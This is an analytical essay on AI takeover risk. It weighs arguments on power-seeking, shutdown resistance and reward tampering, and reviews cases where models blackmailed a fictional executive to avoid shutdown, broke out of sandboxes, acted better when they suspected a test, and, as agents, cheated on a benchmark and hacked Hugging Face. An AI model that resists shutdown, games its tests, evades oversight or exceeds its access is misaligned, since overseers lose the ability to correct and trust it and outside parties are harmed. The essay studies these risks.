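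Making researchers more productive doesn't speed up the whole field by the same amount. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress this way would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observes. If the observed gain were fourfold, that estimate would require a gain of about 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagrees and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. If that guess is right, a fourfold gain would put Anthropic close to doubling the pace of AI research, whereas by its own estimate it would still be far away.

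People also still take part in all of this research. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but did none of the measured work with full autonomy. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at the company. If a fifth of the work must be done at human speed, the whole can go at most five times faster, however fast the AI is. A company could remove that limit by giving up the review, but it would lose one of the ways it might discover that something has gone wrong.

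### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to the assumption that a capable system will become a powerful one. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people did thousands of years ago, but they have far more power because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can also make people more powerful, and that a capable system has only as much power as people allow it. They recommend precautions that other industries already use, such as giving a program only the access it needs and installing circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong.

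They also doubt that a machine could be vastly better than people at the skills a takeover would require. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Political forecasting, unlike chess, may leave very little room to improve on the best humans, because so much of what happens depends on chance.

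The persuasion trials fit that prediction so far. AI beat experts at changing opinions, but the most it got anyone to do was give some pence to charity. It's harder to be confident that people will keep AI's power limited, since some companies have already given agents credit cards and staff. Better tools and knowledge also help AI agents. An agent with a bank account and a lawyer can draw on much of what people have built over centuries. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that banks and courts can take those advantages away, which is a strong reply as long as the agent depends on them.

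### Whether AI could cause extinction

AI systems could overpower humanity without killing everyone, but extinction is the outcome that gets the most attention. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether AI could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would want to. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025).

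Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. People live too far apart for the bombs to hit everyone. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

The team considered a pandemic a more plausible route, but found that even an extremely deadly disease would leave survivors. If it infected all of the roughly eight billion people alive and killed 99.99 per cent of them, the number left would be

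8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

Vermeer says that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a disease would have to kill 99.99995 per cent of humanity. The team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. But the AI would still have to find and kill the people in communities that had isolated themselves.

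Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the mass of plastic made each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to have the gases made without international monitors noticing. This threat comes closest of the three to refuting the hypothesis, because no group of survivors could escape it by moving.

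According to Vermeer, none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim for extinction and control the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would also need to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and to keep working after society collapsed in order to kill the remaining survivors. The last requirement would be especially hard to meet today, because people still maintain the power stations and make the chips. Vermeer nevertheless thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps without meaning to.

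The study's standard of proof is unusual, since a scenario can be worth worrying about long before the case for it is conclusive. The study also covered only threats that people already understand. It is fair to object that a superintelligence might invent others, but an argument that relies on weapons nobody can describe can't be tested.

Another reply is that an AI already in control would not need to hurry. Conquerors rarely have to kill most of a population. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered within five days of the German invasion, after Germany bombed Rotterdam and threatened to bomb other cities. Fewer than one in a thousand of its roughly nine million people had died. Once in control of the world, an AI could spend decades on whatever it wanted to do next. It would no longer have to hide, and it could look for isolated communities one at a time and make people build the machines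 that would replace them. Most of the obstacles that the RAND team identified apply to a sudden attack by an AI that isn't yet in control.

This reply assumes that the AI can gain control. Germany took the Netherlands while killing very few of its people, but it had soldiers to occupy the streets. An AI in a data centre would need soldiers, police or robots of its own to enforce its orders.

An AI that failed to cause extinction could still do enormous harm. If 800,000 people survived the imagined pandemic, more than 7.99 billion would have died. A disease that infected everyone and killed one person in a hundred would kill 80 million. An AI that released it would avoid two of the greatest difficulties in the RAND study, pursuing survivors and outlasting society. It also wouldn't need to aim for extinction, because it could kill that many people as a threat or as a means to something else.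 The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the RAND report as finding that AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

### The chances to stop it

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the checkpoints argument, which holds that people would have several chances to stop a superintelligence before it threatened humanity. Somebody would have to build it, and people would have to give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, give it access to weapons and then fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and his co-authors add that an AI that depended on people for energy and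 chips would want to preserve them, just as people need the plants that produce oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, asked whether, if an AI tried to kill people, they wouldn't notice and turn off the computers. He has since warned that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through people who misuse it.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that checkpoints offer little protection once a superintelligence exists. The system could earn its own money and break into weapons systems without waiting for permission. It could keep backups in many places, or become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would hurt everyone. These arguments follow almost directly from the definition of a superintelligence, so they don't carry over to systems with ordinary human skills. A human-level hacker often fails and leaves evidence. Against human-level systems, an off switch and control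 over the chip supply are serious defences, at least until the systems are very numerous.

They see the decision whether to build a superintelligence as a more promising checkpoint. But it would work only if people recognised a dangerous system in advance and agreed not to build it. Models have gained abilities that their developers didn't predict, and tools for studying how a model works can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading developer joined.

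Having several checkpoints helps less than one might expect, because the same commercial pressure affects several of them at once. A company in a hurry to build a system will probably also be in a hurry to connect it to the world, and slow to switch it off. If five checkpoints each had an independent 50 per cent chance of preventing a disaster, only about 3 per cent of potential disasters would get past them all. The share would be higher if the checkpoints tended to fail together.

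Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts they would be enough. In his scenario, people catch some AI systems causing trouble early on but keep using AI. He compares hostile AI systems to a population on the edge of revolution, which mostly avoids hopeless attacks on the government and then rises quickly when it sees a chance to win. If he is right, years of good behaviour are weak evidence that a system is safe.

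Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026), reports that one such incident led OpenAI to pause some training that year, after it found that its models had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged slower development. Anthropic had already said it wanted the world to have a way to pause AI.

People who trust in checkpoints can point out that OpenAI responded to a warning sign in 2026 by stopping some of its training, even though its rivals were close behind. Swoboda and colleagues had argued that developers who could not agree to a pause in 2023 were unlikely to act responsibly when more was at stake. OpenAI had far more at stake in 2026, so its decision to stop some training weakens that argument.

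Sceptics can point out that the pause came after the models had broken into another company's systems. It covered only some training, and OpenAI could decide for itself when to end it. Ghaffary also reports little agreement about what should happen next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for government regulation. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that the companies would pace themselves safely, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators.

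OpenAI could pause its training because it still controlled the chips the training ran on. If copies of a model were running on servers that someone else had rented, the developer would have to identify the companies that owned those servers and get their help.

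## Why such a system might act against people

Billions of people can already talk, spend money, hire others and use computers, and most of them never do anyone severe harm. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime counted about 458,000 intentional killings worldwide in 2021, roughly one for every 17,000 people, though that leaves out most deaths in war, where ordinary people kill under orders. Anyone who expects machines with these abilities to behave worse than people has to explain what holds people back and why it wouldn't hold back a machine.

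### What restrains people

Sympathy is probably the most important restraint, since most people find it distressing to hurt somebody. Language models learn from a huge amount of writing by people who feel this way, and they can describe the feeling well. But a system could understand this feeling without being restrained by it, just as a con artist understands what will hurt his victims and does it anyway. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio warns against assuming that future systems will share people's basic instincts, because developers build them very differently, for example to maximise a reward.

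People are also easy to injure, so they take a risk when they attack others. A program has no body to hurt, and if somebody deletes one copy, others may survive. People can still threaten to switch it off, but that threat works only on a system whose goals depend on staying on. Such a system also has a reason to stop people from reaching the switch.

People depend on one another for food, medical care and manufactured goods, so a person whom others refuse to deal with is in serious trouble. AI systems currently depend on people even more, for electricity, chips and repairs. Bengio thinks this may not last, because an AI with the skills of a robotics researcher could speed up the development of robots that would do this work in people's place.

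Courts can make the owner of an AI system pay damages, which gives the owner a reason to control it. Rules addressed to the machine may work less well. Bengio imagines a developer who gives a system a main goal, G, and S, a rough description in ordinary language of what is unacceptable. There is no problem if the system can easily achieve G under every reading of S. If it can't, it will tend to find a reading of S that allows G, much as a company's lawyers look for ways to profit within the letter of the law. For example, a system told to empty a building without evicting anyone might turn off the heating until the tenants left.

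Finally, a person usually needs helpers to harm thousands of people, and helpers can refuse. An agent can instead use copies of itself, which probably wouldn't refuse. Agents also weaken this restraint on people who already mean harm. A fraudster who once needed twenty callers, any of whom might have gone to the police, may now need only software.

At present, the most effective restraints on the machines are their dependence on people and their owners' fear of lawsuits, and neither requires a machine to care about anyone. But weak restraints alone don't explain why a machine would cause harm. A spreadsheet has no sympathy or fear of prison, and it doesn't attack anyone. Something must also lead a machine to act harmfully.

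### Whether intelligence is dangerous in itself

One suggestion is that general intelligence alone would make an AI dangerous, even if its goals matched people's. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that human history is much less reassuring than it looks. Our species is about 300,000 years old and has already invented several ways to destroy itself, including nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years and survived four mass extinctions without ever endangering themselves. Klotz calls general intelligence "inherently dual-use", because the understanding that lets a species change its surroundings also lets it disrupt them in ways it can't predict.

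The evolutionary evidence for this is weak. Klotz compares one species, humans, with whole lineages, and the ancestors of humans survived the same mass extinctions as the ancestors of today's horseshoe crabs. Horseshoe crabs are also unusual, since most species without general intelligence have died out. Klotz cites a finding that larger-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction, but that risk comes from their long pregnancies and small litters, which have no bearing on software. Species without general intelligence may also endanger themselves. Some geologists think that cyanobacteria, another of his examples of long survival, released so much oxygen that they helped cause an ice age across most of the planet.

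His point is plausible in a more modest form, which is that a powerful system can do great damage through consequences that neither it nor its owner foresaw. But that damage would be accidental, so it gives no reason to think that a machine would work against people.

### Any goal with any level of intelligence

The standard argument is that a very capable system could have almost any goal, that training will probably give it one nobody intended, and that many such goals would lead it to seek power and resist being switched off.

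The argument begins with the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's name in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) for the idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a system could be brilliant at science and strategy and use all of that skill to make paper clips. If Bostrom is right, people can't assume that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be good. But the thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so it gives no reason to think that a harmful one is likely.

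The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object in *Ratio* that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. But a system would need general intelligence to escape human control, and in people that includes the ability to reflect on their ends and change them. It seems odd, in their example, that a machine built to win at Go could work out that taking over the world would improve its chances, yet could never consider whether anything matters more than Go. They conclude that the argument as usually stated is invalid, though they don't claim to have shown that AI is safe.

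The usual reply is that the orthogonality thesis allows for a machine that can reason extensively about ethics, conclude that people consider mass murder wrong, or even that it is wrong, and still have no motivation to avoid it. An atheist can accurately describe what a religion forbids without wanting to obey it. Müller and Cannon would have a stronger case if moral knowledge necessarily motivated whoever had it, but philosophers have disputed that for centuries.

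The argument can also rest on a much weaker premise. A very intelligent system may well abandon some goals when it reflects on them, but it would still be dangerous if it kept a single harmful goal or acted before reflecting. Highly intelligent people have devoted their lives to number theory, to prayer and to conquest, so reflection doesn't seem to lead everyone to the same goals.

### How training could produce the wrong goal

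Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, without writing its goals into it directly. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many different goals would produce the same good scores in training but very different behaviour later. They compare this with evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sugar because sugary food supplied energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. This is why MIRI expects a superintelligence to have the wrong goals.

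An AI system can act against its developers' intentions if they reward the wrong thing, as small experiments have shown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes and was rewarded for seeing few dry ones. It learned to put a bucket over its head, so that it couldn't see any, and stopped watering. Another system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's top edge. It stood the red block on end instead.

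In other cases the reward is right, but the system still learns the wrong goal. An agent trained to open chests with keys came to treat collecting keys as a goal too. In places with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, and it cut down whole forests when it moved elsewhere.

Thorstad doesn't think these cases support the fear of catastrophe, because they involve very simple systems and very small mistakes. Every machine will probably be misaligned to some degree. One that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. A system would want to disempower humanity only if it cared far too little about people losing control, or cared so much about something else that it outweighed anything people lost.

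Thorstad also points out that language models understand what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone if it were such a machine and had that single aim. It answered that it would not, because its purpose would be to save lives and prevent suffering.

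The test shows that GPT-4o could tell what its imaginary employer would have wanted. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do while working on a long task with a large reward at stake, and in some experiments models have broken rules that they could state. The analogy with evolution is also limited, because developers can test a model for unwanted goals and retrain it, whereas evolution had no such way to find and correct early humans' liking for sweetness for its own sake. But developers can correct only the faults they find, and a capable system with a harmful goal would have a reason to hide it.

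Thorstad also asks for evidence of a flaw serious enough to make a system disempower everyone, but the argument about human-like interaction claims only severe harm. An agent with a much smaller flaw, such as giving slightly too much weight to its sales target, could still talk a few thousand pensioners into ruinous investments.

### Agents that write down their goals

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language agents make this part of the problem easier. They define a language agent as a program that stores its goals, plans and memories as ordinary sentences and uses a language model to decide what to do next. Its owner can give it a goal in plain English instead of inventing a numerical reward that might not capture what the owner wants. The model can use common sense to fill in what the owner left out, and anyone worried about the agent can read its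 plans.

This is an advantage over an agent whose goals exist only as patterns in a network, and companies already use it when they monitor their agents' written reasoning. But the sentences describe only part of what determines the agent's behaviour, because the model that reads them also has tendencies from training that nobody wrote down. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always accurately describe how it reached a decision. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints in test questions and found that models which used the hints usually didn't mention them.

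Since 2023, developers have also started training many agents by trial and error on long tasks, which brings back the numerical rewards that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped to avoid. The safety that readable goals provide therefore depends on whether developers ensure that an agent's written plans reflect its actual goals, and training that rewards only results does not help them do this.

### Why different goals might lead to the same means

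Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that a machine might come into conflict with people even if its goal seems harmless. A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi, for example, would have a reason to avoid being turned off, because it could then no longer calculate, and a reason to acquire more chips, because they would let it calculate faster. Omohundro thought that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources. Bostrom's 2012 paper generalised this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Besides survival and resources, his list of widely useful means includes keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and developing better technology.

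Thorstad objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. And an agent that seeks some money or power might still have no interest in ruling the world, just as most people want to get paid but hardly anyone tries to take over the planet.

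Sympathy and respect for law keep Thorstad, like most people, from robbing banks. A machine with similar values would presumably behave similarly, so instrumental convergence can't establish by itself that a machine would act against people. It can only explain why a machine without those values might do so, even in pursuit of a goal as harmless as calculating pi.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's list in "Instrumental Divergence". He asked what a rational agent with randomly chosen basic desires would tend to do. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, protect its present desires and keep more choices open for later. He did not find that it would generally tend to acquire resources or improve itself, and he concluded that his results support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering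 people might reduce the agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

But Gallow's result concerns desires picked at random, and somebody chose the desires of an agent that runs a business. Money and computing power help with nearly everything companies ask of agents, so an agent doing such work would often have a reason to acquire them even if an agent with random desires would not.

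### A small decision tree

An example with three outcomes illustrates the argument for expecting machines to resist shutdown. Suppose an agent first chooses whether to let its owner switch it off. If it does, the outcome is Off. If it doesn't, it then chooses between outcomes A and B. Under its goal, the three outcomes have the values 3, 2 and 1, in one of six possible orders.

| Value of Off | Value of A | Value of B | Best first choice |
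|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Accept shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Accept shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best for four of the six goals. The agent has no fear of death or love of life in any of them. It stays on only because two of the three outcomes lie that way. If n different outcomes are available to an agent that stays on, the share of goals that favour staying on is

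n / (n + 1)

With 99 such outcomes, the share is 99 per cent.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a general result of this kind using Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. They defined an agent's power in a state roughly as the value of the best future it could reach from there, averaged over many possible goals. For example, if the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach only one outcome has power 1/2, and an agent that can choose between two has power 2/3.

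To compare goals, they take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle which states get which rewards. Suppose the futures that one choice makes possible include a copy of those that a second choice makes possible. Then, under certain conditions on the layout of the states, at least as many shuffles favour the first choice as favour the second. It follows that, for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, most shuffles favour avoiding a permanent shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, an agent that lets a ghost catch it is stuck on the "game over" screen, while one that stays alive can reach thousands of other situations. Most goals therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's score.

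The proof assumes that the agent always makes the best possible choice and can see everything relevant about its situation. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real systems rarely meet either condition, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They did not prove that agents would harm anyone, and they say they don't yet have a formal understanding of when seeking power would disempower other agents.

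### What the counting leaves out

Thorstad's main criticism of the theorem is that counting goals doesn't show which goals a machine is likely to have. He imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values would turn him into a robber, but he was never at serious risk of having them swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would make many more ways of shuffling the values favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

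Thorstad also shows that counting goals in this way can give a strange result. Suppose the owner replaces Off with a place he calls Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains eight outcomes and staying outside still leads only to A or B, then Dreamland contains the best of the ten outcomes for 80 per cent of goals. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would therefore choose to enter Dreamland.

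If that is correct, developers can easily make agents safe. More likely, a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep in eight ways is hardly better than being off, and would value all eight about equally. The number of outcomes would then no longer determine what the agent does. The same doubt applies to the 99 outcomes outside the off switch, since an agent might not care about the differences between most of them.

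The theorem still shows that an agent can have a reason to stay on without any survival instinct. This answers the common objection that only people who imagine machines as living creatures could expect them to resist being switched off. The theorem doesn't address how often trained systems will act on that reason. An agent may also protect its off switch in order to continue a harmless task, such as watering tomatoes. Its resistance would matter mainly if it was already doing harm and somebody needed to stop it.

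### Agents that take control of their own reward

A different argument applies even if developers always reward the right behaviour. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward and learns to act in ways that bring more of it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would interfere with the source of its reward.

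In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera shows the number to an agent, which acts to maximize its reward. From what the agent has seen so far, its reward could depend on either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. To find out which, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper. From then on, the agent works to control what the camera sees, regardless of the state of the world.

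A machine whose goal is to go on seeing a 1 on a piece of paper for ever would be dangerous, even though the goal sounds harmless. It could always use more energy to protect its camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and people who might take the paper away. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and if it won, they would have none left to live on.

Cohen and colleagues rely on six assumptions, which can be paraphrased as follows:

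1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations of how its surroundings work, including where its reward comes from.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and experiments when that is worthwhile.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
4. Testing the two explanations would cost it little reward.
5. Its set of actions is rich enough that it can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
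6. It can probably beat less capable agents, such as people, at any contest it is possible to win.

Acting in the world as people do matters for the fifth assumption. A program that can only place stones on a Go board cannot put a piece of paper in front of anything. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that internet access could give an advanced AI many complex actions. An agent that can also pay people could hire someone to hold up the paper. The sixth assumption is, in effect, that an attack would succeed, which is doubtful unless the AI is superintelligent.

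The third is open to doubt for language models. Before any reinforcement learning, they learn from text in which people nearly always care about things in the world and only rarely about the signals that report them. That could give a model a strong bias towards the intended explanation. Cohen and colleagues discuss learning by imitating people as one remedy, though they have concerns about it. Another is myopia, which means making an agent care only about the near future. An agent that cared about its reward only for the next hour would have no reason to defend a camera against asteroids.

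In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), Turner argues that reward changes a system during training, but that the system needn't come to value it. A robot that learned to garden through rewards might care about gardens rather than reward. If it realised that tampering with its reward would change what it cared about, it might refuse, as many people refuse a drug they know would feel wonderful.

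A defender of the argument can reply that an agent will behave as Cohen and colleagues predict, regardless of its deeper motive, if it keeps revising its idea of success to match whatever brings reward. That is true, but it leaves open whether training produces such agents. Bengio adds that an agent that had seized control of its reward would then have a reason to preserve itself, to keep that control.

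### Whether trade would pay better than conflict

Even a machine with unfriendly goals might find people more useful alive and cooperative. Enemies in nature often leave each other alone when they benefit from it. Ethiopian wolves mostly ignore young gelada monkeys, which would be easy prey, apparently because the wolves catch more rodents when they hunt among the herd. Greater intelligence would make it easier for a machine to attack people, but also to bargain with them or keep out of their way.

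Economists have a reason to expect gains from trade even between very unequal partners. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still benefits from employing him, because typing would take time away from surgery. By the same reasoning, an AI that was better than people at everything could still gain from hiring them for the work where its advantage was smallest.

This reasoning compares trade with having no dealings at all, whereas a powerful machine might also consider theft. Suppose that a machine and the people around it have resources worth 100 in total. Trade would add 20, which they would split equally. A war would destroy 20 and leave the other 80 to the winner. If the machine's share of the original resources is h and its chance of winning is p, war pays better on average when

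80p > h + 10

A machine that holds half of the resources would need more than a 75 per cent chance of winning for fighting to be worthwhile, while one that holds only 5 per cent would need about a 19 per cent chance, because it has much less to lose. For reasons like this, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they have more to lose from conflict. However, a machine with more property would also have more resources to fight with.

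Bengio argues, against hopes of a deal, that deals between rivals hold only when neither side can be confident enough of defeating the other. In the example, a machine certain to win would attack even if it already held 69 of the 100. He compares people facing a superintelligence to the peoples of the Americas when Europeans arrived with far better technology.

The gains from trade might also shrink, perhaps to nothing if robots could do everything that people do. If trade added nothing, the machine with 5 would need only a little over a 6 per cent chance of winning. Horses are a discouraging precedent, because their numbers fell without any war against them. The United States had more than 20 million horses around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. They could still pull a cart, but for most owners the work was no longer worth the cost of the feed.

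## What AI agents with access to the world have done

Beyond arguments about what training and incentives might lead AI agents to do, there is evidence of what agents have done. Researchers have put models in invented situations where harming someone would help them reach a goal, and in 2026 agents that were taking tests broke into the computers of real organisations. A case is stronger evidence for the argument if someone suffered real harm, if the agent was pursuing something other than its assigned task, and if the test conditions don't explain what it did.

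### Blackmail in an invented company

Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known simulation, which Anthropic published as *Agentic Misalignment*. They gave a model control of an email account at a fictional company and told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. Some emails revealed that the company was changing its strategy and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, would shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. Others revealed that Johnson was having an affair, though nobody suggested that the model use this information.

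The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each of 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Johnson in 96 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. Instructions against such behavior reduced the blackmail but didn't end it. The blackmail stopped when the researchers removed both the conflict over strategy and the threat of replacement, so the models weren't misbehaving at random.

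Johnson was fictional, so nobody was harmed. Some models used blackmail even when the emails made clear that their replacement would have the same goal, so a shutdown would have done little to hinder that goal. This is evidence against the explanation that the models were excessively devoted to their task and used blackmail because they couldn't promote American industry once they were off. It doesn't establish a desire to survive either, because a model trained on many stories about machines facing shutdown may just be continuing a familiar plot.

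The test conditions explain much of the blackmail. Lynch and colleagues deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, and put the evidence of the affair right next to the threat. A model might also have guessed that it was being tested, and in one version they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider this before acting. It used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was a test. That counts against the idea that models misbehave only when they can tell that nothing is at stake. But the researchers didn't control which runs the model took for real, which weakens the comparison. A model that was going to refuse anyway may have been more likely to state that the set-up looked artificial.

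### Harmful answers from narrow training

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) describe another way a model can come to behave badly. They gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with code that contained security holes, without mentioning them. Then they asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful. For instance, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to people who said they were bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Training on the same faulty code had no such effect when the user in the examples had asked for it for a class on computer security, so the deceit in the examples, not the bad code itself, apparently caused the harmful answers.

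This matters for Thorstad's objection that known training failures involve very small mistakes, because here a narrow fault in the training data had broad effects. But the model was answering questions, not carrying out a plan, and most of its answers were still harmless. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found the effect broad but uneven. They could partly predict which answers would later go wrong from activity inside the models before the narrow training, which suggests that this training brings out existing tendencies. They also tried different training schedules to teach the narrow task without the wider damage, but found none that worked better.

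### What such experiments can establish

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In the most famous of those projects, the psychologist Herbert Terrace thought that a chimpanzee called Nim was forming sentences in sign language, until he studied the videotapes and saw that Nim was mostly copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They argue that scheming researchers repeat the faults of the ape research by crediting models with human traits too readily, relying on anecdotes, and lacking a clear theory of what they are looking for.

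The second complaint is not entirely fair to the blackmail experiment, which had control conditions and 100 runs per model. The first is harder to answer. In its summary of the experiment, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning". The researchers observed the models writing reasons before sending an email, but a model's written reasons don't always match how it reached a decision. An executive who receives a threat is no better off if the sender has no intentions, but the distinction matters for predicting when models will behave this way. If the models were playing out a story, the behaviour should appear mainly in situations that resemble one, whereas a stable tendency would also appear in mundane situations.

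Newer models do much better on related tests by Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. The model could complete most of the tasks only by breaking out. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1 per cent.

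Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Suppose a model never breaks out when it suspects a test, but does so 31 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in nine scenarios out of ten, its score will be 3.1 per cent, which is a poor guide to what it does when it believes the stakes are real.

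### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well agents could exploit flaws in software. On 8 July it began launching tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly sold model, run with its filters against hacking switched off. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

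The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to complete in the prescribed way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but in their reasoning they wrongly assumed that a scoring program would read the record of their work and disqualify them. Fortune had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers at Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

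The agents' assigned aim, passing a test, wasn't malicious, but pursuing it too hard doesn't explain everything they did. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't have agreed to this. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and others recruited volunteers and pressured them. The agents may have cooperated partly because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings. Many of the volunteers also had little to lose, since they were almost out of time or expected the scorer to disqualify them.

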